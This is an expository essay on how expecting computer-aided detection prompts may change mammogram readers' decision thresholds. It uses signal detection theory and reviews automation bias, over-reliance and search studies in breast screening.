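# How expecting computer advice can shift a person's decision threshold before the advice appears

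## Thresholds, prompts and the moment of decision

In breast screening, a specialist called a reader examines a mammogram, a set of X-ray images of a woman's breasts, and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Since 1998, readers have been able to use computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on the image. These marks, called prompts, are meant to catch what the reader has overlooked. But the software may also affect the reader's decision before any prompts appear, because a reader who expects them may judge the image by a different standard from the one she would use alone.

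Suppose a mammogram reader notices a faintly suspicious area. Without the software, she would probably recall the woman to be safe, although she doubts that it is cancer. With the software, she knows that more information will follow, so she provisionally decides against recall and waits. If a prompt appears on the area, she looks again and may well recall the woman. If none appears, she keeps her provisional decision and the woman is not recalled. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) use a hypothetical case much like this one in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* to illustrate how an aid might lead people to miss things.

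In the example, the reader's decision threshold changes, meaning the strength of evidence she requires before she raises an alarm. An anticipatory shift is a change in this threshold that comes from expecting advice, before any advice is on the screen. The idea also applies outside medicine. Alberdi and colleagues describe the general situation as one in which a person watches for cues that may or may not indicate a real target and must decide whether to raise an alarm. A radar operator looking for aircraft on a collision course and a nurse watching a patient's vital signs are both in this situation.

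### Evidence and threshold

Signal detection theory is the standard way of separating how well people can see a difference from how willing they are to report one. Psychologists applied it first to perception and later to memory, lie detection, jury verdicts and medical diagnosis. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that each case gives the observer some amount of evidence, which the theory treats as a single number. For a mammogram, the number might be something like how suspicious the worst-looking area seems. Cases with a target produce higher numbers on average than cases without one, but both kinds vary, so a plot of how often each value occurs shows two overlapping humps. The overlap includes healthy breasts that look suspicious and cancers that look unremarkable.

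The observer deals with the overlap by setting a threshold, known in the theory as the criterion, and answering "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds it. A "yes" is a hit if there is a target and a false alarm if there isn't. A "no" to a target is a miss. The hit rate is the share of targets that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that get one.

From those two rates come two measures. Discriminability, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two humps in units of their standard deviation:

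d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The second measure, c, locates the threshold:

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

When c is zero, the threshold sits where the two curves cross, and the observer favours neither answer. The observer is reluctant to say "yes" when c is positive and ready to say it when c is negative.

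Stanislaw and Todorov give an example in which the humps have means of 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is at 0.5. The observer catches 93.32% of targets and raises a false alarm on 30.85% of non-targets. The corresponding z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d' is 2.0 and c is −0.5. The first row of the table shows their example, and the other two rows move the threshold to the right while keeping the humps in place.

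| Threshold | Hit rate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 30.9% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 6.7% | 2.0 | +0.5 |

The observers in the top and bottom rows are equally good at telling targets from non-targets, but the one in the bottom row requires more evidence before she reports a target. As a result, she misses more than four times as many targets and raises far fewer false alarms. She could reduce both kinds of error at once only if the humps overlapped less, which would require better perceptual skill or a better image.

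Radiologists call the hit rate "sensitivity", meaning the share of cancers that readers recall. Instead of the false-alarm rate, they report specificity, which is one minus that rate, or the share of healthy cases that readers do not recall. Many psychologists, Stanislaw and Todorov among them, use "sensitivity" for d' instead. In the radiologists' sense, sensitivity falls whenever a reader raises her threshold, even if her discriminability is unchanged. One therefore cannot tell from a fall in sensitivity alone whether the reader has become worse at distinguishing cancers from healthy cases or has raised her threshold. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A reader who changes only her threshold moves along her curve, while one whose discriminability improves moves to a higher curve.

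Because cancer is rare in screening, lowering the threshold adds many more false alarms than it prevents misses. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, put its prevalence at about 0.3% of cases. At that rate, 30 of every 10,000 women screened have cancer. Using the humps from the table (real readers' humps will differ), a reader with a threshold of 0.5 misses 2 cancers and recalls roughly 3,100 women, all but 28 of them healthy. With a threshold of 1.5, she misses 9 and recalls about 690. The threshold therefore largely determines how much work the screening service creates for itself. Alberdi and colleagues call the total rate of correct and false alarms the alarm response rate, and note that most systems can function only while it stays below some limit.

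Thresholds vary with circumstances, and sometimes an instruction is enough to shift them. Stanislaw and Todorov cite work on juries in which the definition of reasonable doubt affected how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they could tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. They also describe how L. H. Garland pointed out in 1949 that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Differences in the radiologists' thresholds turned out to be part of the explanation.

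Moving the threshold leaves d' unchanged only if the curves for targets and non-targets are both normal and have the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov warn that equal spread is often doubtful. Testing for it requires observers to rate their confidence on a scale, because yes-or-no answers alone are not enough. In their made-up example of such ratings, where the non-targets vary more than the targets, d' ranges from 0.84 to 1.86 depending on which point of the scale counts as "yes". An experimenter could therefore easily mistake a moved threshold for a change in skill, or the reverse.

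Over nine months, Evans and colleagues added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The practice's fourteen radiologists together missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference was not statistically significant. Evans and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with a decision threshold that rises when targets are rare.

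That reading is reasonable but probably incomplete. Putting the pooled percentages into the two formulas gives a c of +0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, which matches the proposed shift. But d' also drops, from 1.79 in the laboratory to 1.37 in the clinic. The drop could come from unequal humps, from pooling fourteen people with different thresholds, or from the radiologists looking less thoroughly in the clinic. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reviews laboratory work on rare targets that supports both changes, with people demanding more evidence before they report a target and also stopping their search sooner. The two changes are easy to confuse, and the same problem will arise in interpreting what people do when they expect a computer's help.

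### What the software does, and when readers see it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates CAD as a medical device. Under its guidance for manufacturers, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), detection software is meant to identify, mark or otherwise direct attention to parts of an image that may reveal abnormalities. Companion FDA guidance distinguishes this from diagnostic software, which also gives, for example, the probability that a marked lump is malignant, and from triage software, which takes over or reduces some part of the clinician's work. With a pure detection aid, the reader still decides what a marked area is and whether it warrants recall.

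Designers tune such software to miss little, so it produces many false prompts. *Computer Aided Detection*, a chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues in a handbook on medical image perception, gives figures for the R2 ImageChecker M1000, once the market leader in mammography. Its sensitivity was as high as 90% in one evaluation, and it placed an average of 2.06 prompts on each case in one study. When only about three women in a thousand have cancer, nearly all of those prompts must be false. The product is meant to raise readers' sensitivity without lowering their specificity, on the assumption that they will easily dismiss the false prompts and benefit from the rest.

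The FDA guidance describes two ways to use the software when reading an image. In concurrent reading, the output is available at any time during interpretation, so the reader may see prompts from the start. In second-reader use, the reader interprets the image first, and the prompts appear immediately afterwards. Alberdi and colleagues describe second-reader use as typical in mammography, with the reader interpreting the mammogram, activating the tool, checking whether the prompts point to anything she has overlooked, and revising her assessment if necessary. Her conclusion before the prompts appear is her provisional decision, whether or not she writes it down.

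In the prescribed procedure for second-reader use, as Alberdi and colleagues describe it, a reader who has decided to recall should not change her mind after seeing the prompts. This safeguard means that prompts can add recalls but never remove them, so in theory the software can do no harm. The argument assumes that the reader's provisional decision, made before seeing the prompts, is the one she would have made without the software.

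Some experimental evidence supports holding the prompts back. Kunar trained volunteers with no background in radiology to look for cancers pasted into normal mammograms, and showed the prompts either with the image or only after a first search. The volunteers missed fewer cancers overall when they searched first, and they raised no more false alarms. (In another experiment, Kunar let people choose whether to call up the prompts, and they did so on only 34% of trials.) She reasoned that a bright red box grabs attention and influences the first impression of the image. The result helps establish which procedure is better for people who have the software, but it is less informative about anticipation, because the volunteers knew in both conditions that they would get prompts. Testing the effect of that knowledge also requires a condition in which people expect no help.

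### Before, during and after the prompt

A tool can affect a decision when the reader expects to use it, when she sees its output, and as she grows used to it over time.

The most familiar effect comes from seeing the output. In the handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues quote a reader whom other researchers observed using CAD. She said that without the prompt she would probably let the case go, but having seen it she would probably recall. Readers in the same research also took the lack of a prompt as a reason not to recall. In both cases, readers were using a detection aid as if it were a diagnostic one.

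People grow used to a tool over weeks and months. Alberdi and colleagues find no decisive evidence for the common assumption that experience corrects the errors a tool induces because users learn its weaknesses, and they call this view one-sided. Readers do learn from experience that the software is fallible, but they also learn that it is usually right about the kinds of cancer it targets, and they may naturally form the habit of treating an unmarked image as a healthy one.

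Within a single case, an anticipatory shift happens before any prompts appear. The reader has only the image, and the only difference from unaided work is that she knows prompts are coming. Her expectations depend on her past experience with the software, so anticipation is not fully separate from habit, and a newcomer and a veteran may expect quite different things. The timing still makes the idea testable, because a prompt cannot influence a provisional decision that the reader committed to before it appeared. If readers recall fewer doubtful cases at that stage than they do in sessions without the software, the cause must be the expectation or habits they brought with them. This comparison is impossible in concurrent reading, where the effects of expecting prompts and seeing them cannot be separated.

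Even then, a drop in provisional recalls need not mean a higher threshold, because people may not have looked at the suspicious area at all. Kunar cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people covered less of the image on their first look when CAD was to follow than when there was no CAD. Du-Crow and colleagues suggest that people treat the expected prompts as a safety net. In the formulas, raising only the threshold increases c and leaves d' unchanged, whereas a less thorough search should mostly lower d', subject to the warning about unequal humps.

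These effects lead to two kinds of error, whose names come from aviation research. An error of commission happens when a person acts on a computer's wrong advice, as when a reader recalls a healthy woman because of a false prompt. An error of omission happens when a person fails to act on available evidence of a problem because the computer did not flag it, as when a reader passes over a visible cancer that has no prompt. Researchers group both under automation bias, meaning errors that a person makes with a tool and would not have made without it. In screening, missing a cancer is worse than recalling a healthy woman, although false recalls cause anxiety, needless biopsies and cost.

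The reader in the opening example commits an error of omission if the woman has cancer and no prompt appears. A reader who searched carelessly and never noticed the area commits the same error, as does one who intended to recall the woman but changed her mind because no prompt appeared. A log that lists only the prompts and the final decisions would be identical in all three cases.

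## The account: expecting prompts makes readers less ready to raise an alarm

The idea that expecting help can by itself cause a missed cancer comes mainly from four researchers at City University London: Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini of its Centre for Software Reliability, and the psychologist Peter Ayton. In their studies, readers missed more of the cancers that the software left unmarked when they used CAD than when they read without it, and the group doubted that carelessness fully explained this. They presented the idea as a conjecture in both the handbook chapter and the 2009 paper on why computer support sometimes makes decisions worse. The two versions overlap but differ on why a reader would raise her threshold.

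### Waiting for the prompts

In the handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues apply the idea to what they call indeterminate cases, where the reader has noticed something abnormal but is unsure whether it warrants recall. She has already found the area, so she no longer needs CAD for its official purpose, but she has difficulty deciding what the area is.

The reader in the opening example is facing such a case. Without the computer, she would probably recall the woman. Because she expects prompts, she provisionally decides against it, and if no prompt appears, the woman is not recalled. This spares the woman a needless recall if she is healthy, but if she has cancer, she loses the chance of early treatment.

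The device's 1998 label warned users not to drop a finding merely because the software had failed to mark it, so a reader who cancels a recall because no prompt appeared is arguably ignoring that warning. A reader who waits for a prompt before deciding to recall is not, because they follow the prescribed procedure throughout and never change a recall to "no recall". But the software still determines what happens to the patient, who will now be recalled only if a prompt appears. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that simply telling readers not to do this would help little, and might not work at all.

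In signal detection theory, a reader who raises her threshold changes her answer only for cases whose evidence lies between the old and new thresholds. With the two humps used earlier, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 changes the answer for about 9% of cancers and 15% of healthy cases. Among 10,000 women of whom 30 have cancer, that means about 3 women with cancer and 1,500 without. The figures are only illustrative, but waiting might appeal to a reader because nearly all the women affected are healthy.

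Alberdi and colleagues think the software probably won't reliably mark the few cancers in that band, so a reader who waits for a prompt could miss some of them. When they reanalysed an earlier trial, they found that the software tended to miss the same cancers that readers missed without it. A reader who knows only that the software marks up to nine cancers in ten would therefore overestimate its chance of marking a cancer on the images that make her hesitate.

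The conjecture also implies that expecting prompts harms skilled readers' performance most. Only a reader who would have noticed the area and recalled the woman can do worse by waiting for a prompt. A reader who would have overlooked the area, or dismissed it as harmless, misses the cancer with or without the software. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, similarly suggest that more able users may hesitate over a hard-to-detect target and then dismiss it because there is no alert, while less able users miss it anyway. This would happen after users see that there is no alert, so it would explain the same pattern without any shift in threshold beforehand.

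Others had already suspected that CAD alters readers' thresholds. Alberdi and colleagues credit a similar point, made about other studies, to two 2004 sources, a review by Astley and Gilbert and work by Taylor and colleagues. Alberdi's group added the step-by-step account of the indeterminate case, which explains how readers could follow every rule and still miss cancers because of the software.

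### Making room for more alarms

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) add a reason concerning the total number of alarms. It is part of their diagram of how alerting tools might lead people to miss targets. Numbered nodes stand for behaviours and their possible causes, and arrows show whether an increase in one raises or lowers another. Node 1 is the outcome they want to explain, a higher miss rate with the tool than without it.

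Any one of three nodes is enough to lead directly to that outcome. In "Reduced Search" (node 2), the person fails to look for all the suspicious features or to examine all the data. In "Explicit Diagnostic Misuse" (node 3), she gives the prompts more weight than the designers intended, for example by cancelling a recall because no prompt appeared. In "Raised Diagnostic Threshold" (node 4), she requires a stronger sign before raising an alarm without a prompt. Alberdi and colleagues call node 3 explicit because someone, perhaps the user herself, could identify the violation, but a raised threshold is much harder to spot.

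Node 4 is somewhat broader than an anticipatory shift. It would also cover a reader who applies a stricter standard to an area only after seeing that the software left it unmarked, since she too requires more evidence in the absence of a prompt. In the paper's example, though, the shift is anticipatory, because the reader decides against recall on her first examination and waits to see the prompts.

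One route to node 4 begins with a tool that has a high hit rate. This leads to what the diagram labels "Normative reliance" (node 15), where "normative" means consistent with rational decision-making. Users learn from experience that the tool is sensitive, and they rightly treat a prompt as a sign that they may have missed something. A useful tool therefore increases the number of correct alarms, but it may also increase the number of false ones. Users know that the system can't handle too many false alarms. In screening, too many false recalls could leave a service unable to cope with the women who do have cancer. So users compensate for the alarms that come from prompts by raising fewer of their own.

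Alberdi and colleagues think this reaction is reasonable and may be unintentional. But some of the alarms a user gives up may be for real targets, and the prompts will not necessarily lead her to report those targets. She may miss some that she would have caught alone, even though she misses fewer in total. She may also raise her threshold further than the extra alarms justify.

The paper reports no measurements of users' thresholds. The researchers drew the diagram from their own earlier studies and the existing literature, and they expect it to be incomplete. This route also depends on users noticing that alarms have become more frequent. A reader whose prompts lead to only one or two extra recalls in a long session may not notice the increase, and so may see nothing to correct.

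The wish to wait and the pressure to limit alarms could operate together, but they would affect readers under different conditions. A reader who expects the software to help could start waiting on the first day she uses it, but she could adjust to extra alarms only after experiencing them or hearing that they were likely. If a service lifted its limit on recalls, readers would no longer need to offset the alarms added by the prompts, but they could still find it sensible to wait for more information. If the software produced very few false prompts, readers would have little extra workload to offset, but waiting would become more attractive because the prompts would be more informative.

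Both reasons would undermine one safeguard. A designer worried about careless searching might require users to record a provisional decision before they see any prompts. Alberdi and colleagues warn that this could fail if the extra misses come mainly from a raised threshold. A user could carefully search the whole image, find the doubtful area and still record a decision that her expectation of prompts had already altered.

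### Where the word "homeostasis" comes from

Homeostasis usually means keeping a quantity near a set level, as the body does with its temperature by sweating and shivering. The word does not appear in the main text of either the handbook chapter or the 2009 paper, though it seems to suit the idea that readers cut back their own alarms when a tool adds more.

The term "homeostasis mechanism" does appear in a doctoral thesis from the same university, supervised by Strigini and Ayton. In *Automation Bias*, Gadala (2017) lists it among the possible causes of errors that people make with decision-support tools. She attributes the concept and the name to researchers at the Centre for Software Reliability, citing the 2009 paper, and says the literature has not yet widely adopted it. The group therefore seems to have used the label as a working name for a raised diagnostic threshold before Gadala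 put it in writing.

Her definition of the homeostasis mechanism is looser than the name suggests. In the introduction to the thesis, she defines it as a change in the internal threshold that users apply when they respond to cues, with no set level or stated direction. In a fuller description, she writes that users may raise the threshold, and gives the example of not recalling a borderline case until the tool has given its advice. She writes in two other places that users "reduce" the threshold, but this is evidently a slip, because one of those passages repeats the same example and she formally hypothesizes that the threshold is higher when people expect support. She tested that hypothesis in an experiment on treatment decisions for people at risk of glaucoma, an eye disease.

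The thesis also differs from the 2009 paper on reliance. According to Gadala, the mechanism can cause a miss even when the user is not complacent, does not trust the tool and does not rely on it. The first two points fit the earlier work, since Alberdi and colleagues wanted an explanation that did not blame the user. The third is harder to accept, because in the 2009 account the threshold rises through "Normative reliance". A reader who postpones a recall until she has seen the prompts is surely relying on them to some extent, even if she is sceptical of the software in general.

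The label has not become a fixed part of the group's vocabulary. When Gadala and colleagues review the causes of such errors in the introduction to their 2021 report, they warn against reducing them all to complacency or overreliance and cite the 2009 paper, but they do not mention homeostasis there. (The thresholds in that report's title belong to the tool. They determine how much evidence the software needs before it issues an alert.)

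### The comparison with risk homeostasis

Traffic researchers have used the word for a much more ambitious claim. Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, set out his theory of risk homeostasis in 1982. He proposed that people have a target level of risk, which they accept in return for the benefits of an activity, and that they adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it. A driver with better brakes might drive faster or follow the car in front more closely. Wilde argued that safety measures will have no lasting effect on a population's losses from accidents unless something changes the target.

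Critics have questioned what people hold constant, and whether they do so at all. Nobody can observe a target level of risk directly. If accidents stay the same after a safety measure, a defender of the theory can say that drivers returned to their target, and if accidents fall, that the target fell too. Without an independent measure of the target, the theory is compatible with either result. Road deaths per head of population have fallen a long way in many rich countries since the early 1970s. Under a more modest idea, known as risk compensation, people offset some of the safety they gain by taking more risks, but they need not return to any particular level of risk.

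One advantage of the screening version over Wilde's is that a service can count its recalls. However, Alberdi and colleagues describe a limit that the alarm rate must not exceed, rather than a target that readers try to maintain. A service that recalls far fewer women than it could handle therefore has no need to offset the extra recalls that prompts bring. The account would describe homeostasis in the strict sense only if it also assumed that readers have an accustomed rate and return to it even when the service could handle more recalls.

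Some anecdotal evidence supports the idea that readers have an accustomed rate of raising alarms. Gadala quotes radiologists whom Hartswood and colleagues interviewed about their work. One said that after a session with no recalls they would begin to wonder whether they had missed something, and would then find themselves recalling every other case in the next batch. Gadala cites this as an example of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that chance events even out, and as a warning to people who design experiments. But the remark also describes a reader who keeps a rough count of their alarms and lowers their threshold when the count seems too low. If readers do that, they might also raise it when prompts push the count up. The remark is only one person's impression, though, and it concerns a run of cases without recalls, not the expectation of advice.

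A reader might also try to keep something other than recalls steady, such as the number of false recalls, the time a session takes, or her sense of how likely she is to miss a cancer. The last of these is closest to Wilde's theory. If she expects the software to catch what she overlooks, she can raise her own threshold and still feel that the risk of a miss is no greater than before. A tool that caught many overlooked cancers and added almost no false recalls would give her a strong reason to raise her threshold if she were guarding against misses, but very little reason if she were guarding against a rising recall rate.

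### Movement, offset and return

"Homeostasis" can cover claims of different strength. Suppose a reader recalls 50 of every 1,000 women when she works alone, and the prompts would raise this to 65 if her threshold stayed the same. The weakest claim is that her threshold moves when she expects prompts, so that she provisionally recalls some number other than 50. A stronger claim is that this movement offsets the tool's effect, so that she finishes with fewer than 65 recalls, perhaps 58, and raises her threshold further when a tool adds more. The strongest claim is that she returns to 50, and would do so even if a new version of the software would otherwise add 30 recalls instead of 15.

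If she overcompensated, she would fall below 50. That would fit the claim that users offset the tool, but not the claim that they restore a set level, unless they overshoot at first and later correct themselves.

Researchers can show that the threshold moves by comparing the provisional decisions of people who expect advice with those of people who don't, while checking that both groups search equally well. This comparison wouldn't explain why the threshold moved, because a reader who is waiting for more information and one who is making room for extra alarms would both recall fewer women before the advice appears.

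To show an offset, researchers would have to vary how readily the tool gives alerts and see whether users' own thresholds change with it. Gadala cites a small study by Elvers and Elrif that suggests they do. Users tended to become more conservative when the warning tool was set to give alerts on weak evidence. But people can adjust this way in response to the warnings they see, so the finding does not by itself establish that they shift in advance. Gadala says the homeostasis mechanism goes beyond this study because it requires only the presence of a tool. It does in that respect, but it is also a weaker claim in another, because a threshold that moves whenever a tool is present need not follow the tool's setting.

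A return to a set recall rate would be the hardest to show, and existing data give it little support. Alberdi and colleagues report that Fenton and colleagues examined four years of decisions from 43 screening centres and found significantly higher recall rates with CAD. In some other studies, readers recalled fewer healthy women when they used it. Neither result rules out a partial offset, since recalls in Fenton's centres might have risen even more if readers had kept their thresholds unchanged. But readers in general do not seem to return to their earlier recall rate.

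The direction of the shift should also depend on what people expect the tool to do. If software checked the women a reader had chosen to recall and removed those it judged to be healthy, the reader could recall more doubtful cases, because she would expect the software to catch her false alarms. She would also be under less pressure to limit her own recalls, because the software would reduce the total. Both reasons for raising the threshold in ordinary CAD would then become reasons for lowering it.

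The rules of the procedure could have a similar effect. In second-reader use of CAD, a reader can change a provisional "no recall" after seeing the advice, but she is not supposed to withdraw a provisional recall. A reader who is unsure and wants to be able to change her decision therefore has a reason to begin with "no recall". Gadala says that rules against withdrawing an alarm probably make the shift worse. She attributes this point to the 2009 paper, but the argument in that paper rests only on the limit on alarms. If readers could instead withdraw a recall after seeing the advice but not add one, the cautious choice would be to begin with "recall".

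This flexibility lets the account apply to many kinds of tool, but it also means that any shift in the threshold could be taken as confirmation, much as any accident rate can be made to fit Wilde's theory. A higher threshold could be explained as making room for the tool's alarms, and a lower one as trusting the tool to remove false alarms. To avoid this problem, researchers need to establish what people believe the tool will do, and predict the direction of the shift, before they collect the decisions.

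## Rival accounts: what the tool shows, how people search, and who feels responsible

A reader could miss more cancers with CAD even if expecting prompts did not change her threshold. She might reach the same provisional decision as she would alone, then change it because of what the software marked. Or she might search the image less thoroughly and never see the suspicious area. Aviation researchers were studying such effects well before the City group suggested a raised threshold, and the group's diagram allows for them.

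### Acting on what the tool shows

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues introduced the term "automation bias" in 1998, in a study of pilots who made errors of both commission and omission in a simulated flight. As Alberdi and colleagues recount, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then found the same errors among students doing similar monitoring tasks in a laboratory. The researchers told the students who had an automated aid that it could be wrong, but that their other instruments never were. A reliable aid helped the students respond correctly. With an aid that was sometimes wrong, they made more errors than students who had no aid, and many followed it even when the other instruments contradicted it.

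A raised threshold would not easily explain these errors. The threshold matters when the evidence is doubtful, and a student who checked the other instruments had no reason for doubt. A student who made the error must either have failed to check them or have given the aid too much weight.

Meyer, who studied how people respond to warnings, distinguished compliance from reliance. An operator complies when she acts because a warning system has given a signal, and relies on the system when she does nothing because it has indicated that all is well. A reader who recalls a woman because of a prompt is complying, and one who drops a recall because the image is unmarked is relying. A reader who would have dismissed the case anyway is not relying on the software, because she only happens to agree with it. The City group's reader is doing something slightly different from reliance in Meyer's sense,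 because she holds back a recall before the software has indicated anything.

Readers probably respond both to prompts and to their absence. Researchers observed some CAD users recalling patients because of a prompt and others taking the absence of a prompt as reassurance. Alberdi and colleagues also report, citing a case study by Hartswood, Procter and colleagues, that radiologists want to explain why each prompt is there. If they think a prompt needs explaining, they may also find meaning in its absence.

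Reacting to the output can even make a reader miss a cancer that the software has marked correctly. Alberdi and colleagues describe a true prompt surrounded by obviously false ones. The reader concludes that the prompts on the image are unrelated to cancer and dismisses the true one with the rest. A reader who was waiting for prompts would not make this error, because she would want the prompt to settle her doubt.

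### Over-reliance in the laboratory

Melina Kunar's laboratory at the University of Warwick has produced some of the most systematic evidence. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017), Kunar, Watson and colleagues proposed an over-reliance hypothesis, that people come to depend on CAD and so overlook a visible cancer it fails to mark. An earlier small study of radiologists by Zheng and colleagues had suggested that prompts might reduce detection in unmarked areas. The participants in the 2017 study were non-experts, as in Kunar's later experiments on the timing of prompts. They looked for a single cancer in one experiment and for a range of cancerous and benign masses in others.

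Participants missed fewer masses when CAD marked the right place than when it did not. They also missed unmarked masses more often than people searching without CAD did, so the benefit of correct marks cannot by itself explain the difference. Participants who noticed a mass outside the prompted area were also more likely to misidentify it. Careless searching cannot fully explain these errors, because the participants had already found the mass.

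Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested whether the bright box around a suspicious area was responsible by replacing it with a written message beside the mammogram. Their four experiments had 152 participants, who each saw 300 images, 30 of them with cancer. A message such as "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely" appeared with 20 of the cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images. The remaining images had no message in two of the experiments, and in the other two they had a message saying that cancer was absent or not likely.

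Over-reliance persisted without the box. Across the experiments, participants missed more cancers that lacked a positive message and raised more false alarms on healthy images that had one. The difference in misses was larger when every image carried a message, so an explicit all-clear appears to have influenced people more than the absence of a message. The exception was the experiment that showed either "Cancer Likely" or no message, where participants missed more of the cancers that had the message than of those without it. Patterson and Kunar could not explain why.

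In their signal detection analysis, participants were much less willing to report a cancer when there was no positive message, but there was no significant overall difference in d'. The software therefore moved their thresholds through advice that was already on the screen. A researcher who saw only the final decisions could easily mistake this for a shift made before the advice appeared. The experiments also had no condition without messages, so they cannot show whether participants' thresholds were higher than they would have been with no tool at all.

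### Professional readers and wrong suggestions

Wrong computer advice can mislead radiologists too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading findings in breast imaging. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

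A 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan comes closer to isolating how radiologists react to the AI's output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists read 200 mammography examinations, and that the researchers secretly altered 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the recommendation first, they followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they made their own assessment first, they switched from a correct assessment to the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%).

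The 33.9% is the more informative figure, because an anticipatory shift cannot explain why a radiologist abandoned a correct assessment she had made before seeing the advice. However, some of the changes might have happened on any second look, and some of the radiologists who saw the advice first might have made the same mistake without it. Half the examinations showed cancer, and the software was wrong far more often than a clinical product would be, so neither percentage is an estimate of what happens in practice.

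In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some radiology residents who changed a rating after seeing AI output said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said that they trusted it more than their own first judgement. Neither reason was clearly dominant. When residents changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. In another simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents chose the right management in 84.0% of assessments when the AI's risk estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was wrong.

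*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports results that are harder to attribute to readers following the software. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. The researchers chose many cases on which the AI was wrong, including 14 cancers that it missed and 14 healthy cases that it falsely marked. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

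Readers recalled fewer of the falsely marked healthy women, and specificity on those cases rose from 21% to 39%. If they had simply followed the software, they would have recalled more of these women. If we treat the medians as a single reader's results, c rises from −0.68 to 0, while d' falls from −0.25 to −0.56. The d' values are negative because, in these hand-picked cases, readers recalled a larger share of the healthy women than of the women with cancer. The calculation is crude, since what the software showed differed between the two groups of cases, but it suggests that readers had become less willing to recall in general.

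That is consistent with a raised threshold, but it could also be a reaction to the output, because the software displayed a suspicion score with each prompt and a low score may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case in which the three visible prompts had scores of only 10% or 35%. Six of the ten readers marked an area for recall when they worked alone, but only two did so with the AI. All the readers also worked without AI first, so anything else that made them less willing to recall women in the second round would look like an effect of the software.

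### Complacency, or a sensible way to divide attention

Skitka and her colleagues attributed their students' errors, especially the omissions, to complacency or reduced vigilance. Complacency has no agreed definition, but Alberdi and colleagues note that most descriptions involve contentment, little awareness of danger and a failure to examine the raw data carefully. Complacency would explain why someone ignores a reliable instrument in plain view, and it fits the finding that people use a tool more when they say they trust it.

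The human-factors researcher Neville Moray objected that calling operators complacent blames them for what is often a fault in the tool's design. A single missed failure is also too little evidence of complacency, because one has to show that the operator checks less often than a sensible operator would. An operator who watches ten instruments and checks the most reliable one least often will sometimes be slow to notice when it fails. Checking it more often would take time from the instruments that fail more, so her policy may still be the best available.

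Wickens and Dixon argue that operators may knowingly choose to depend on an unreliable tool because they need their attention for other tasks. This should happen most when the workload is high. The City group found extra errors among mammogram readers who said they distrusted the software. Complacency remains plausible for people who trust a tool more than themselves, but researchers need to measure that trust separately because they cannot infer it from the errors alone.

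### Looking at less of the image

A reader who expects a second look with prompts has an obvious reason to make the first look quicker. Alberdi and colleagues think that users who have rightly learned from experience to treat unmarked areas as harmless could search less once they see no prompt. In second-reader use, this habit could also affect the first search.

Prompts can also cut a search short even when readers don't rely on them. Readers need time to examine and dismiss false prompts, and Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the resulting time pressure and mental load could prevent them from finishing the search. AuntMinnie reports that the NHS readers took a median of 25 seconds over cases with no prompts and 34 seconds over cases with four or more. In a busy session, the extra seconds leave less time for everything else, though they do not show that the readers neglected the rest of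 the image.

Eye movements show more directly how readers search, but they are easy to overinterpret. Taib and colleagues found that, on cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Fixations were also slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. The conference abstract gives these durations for healthy cases with false prompts, while AuntMinnie gives them for the missed cancers. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* treats the eye-tracking results as the explanation for the readers' fall in sensitivity. That seems too strong, because the changes are small beside a fall of 32 percentage points, and the number of fixations per second does not show how much of the breast a reader covered.

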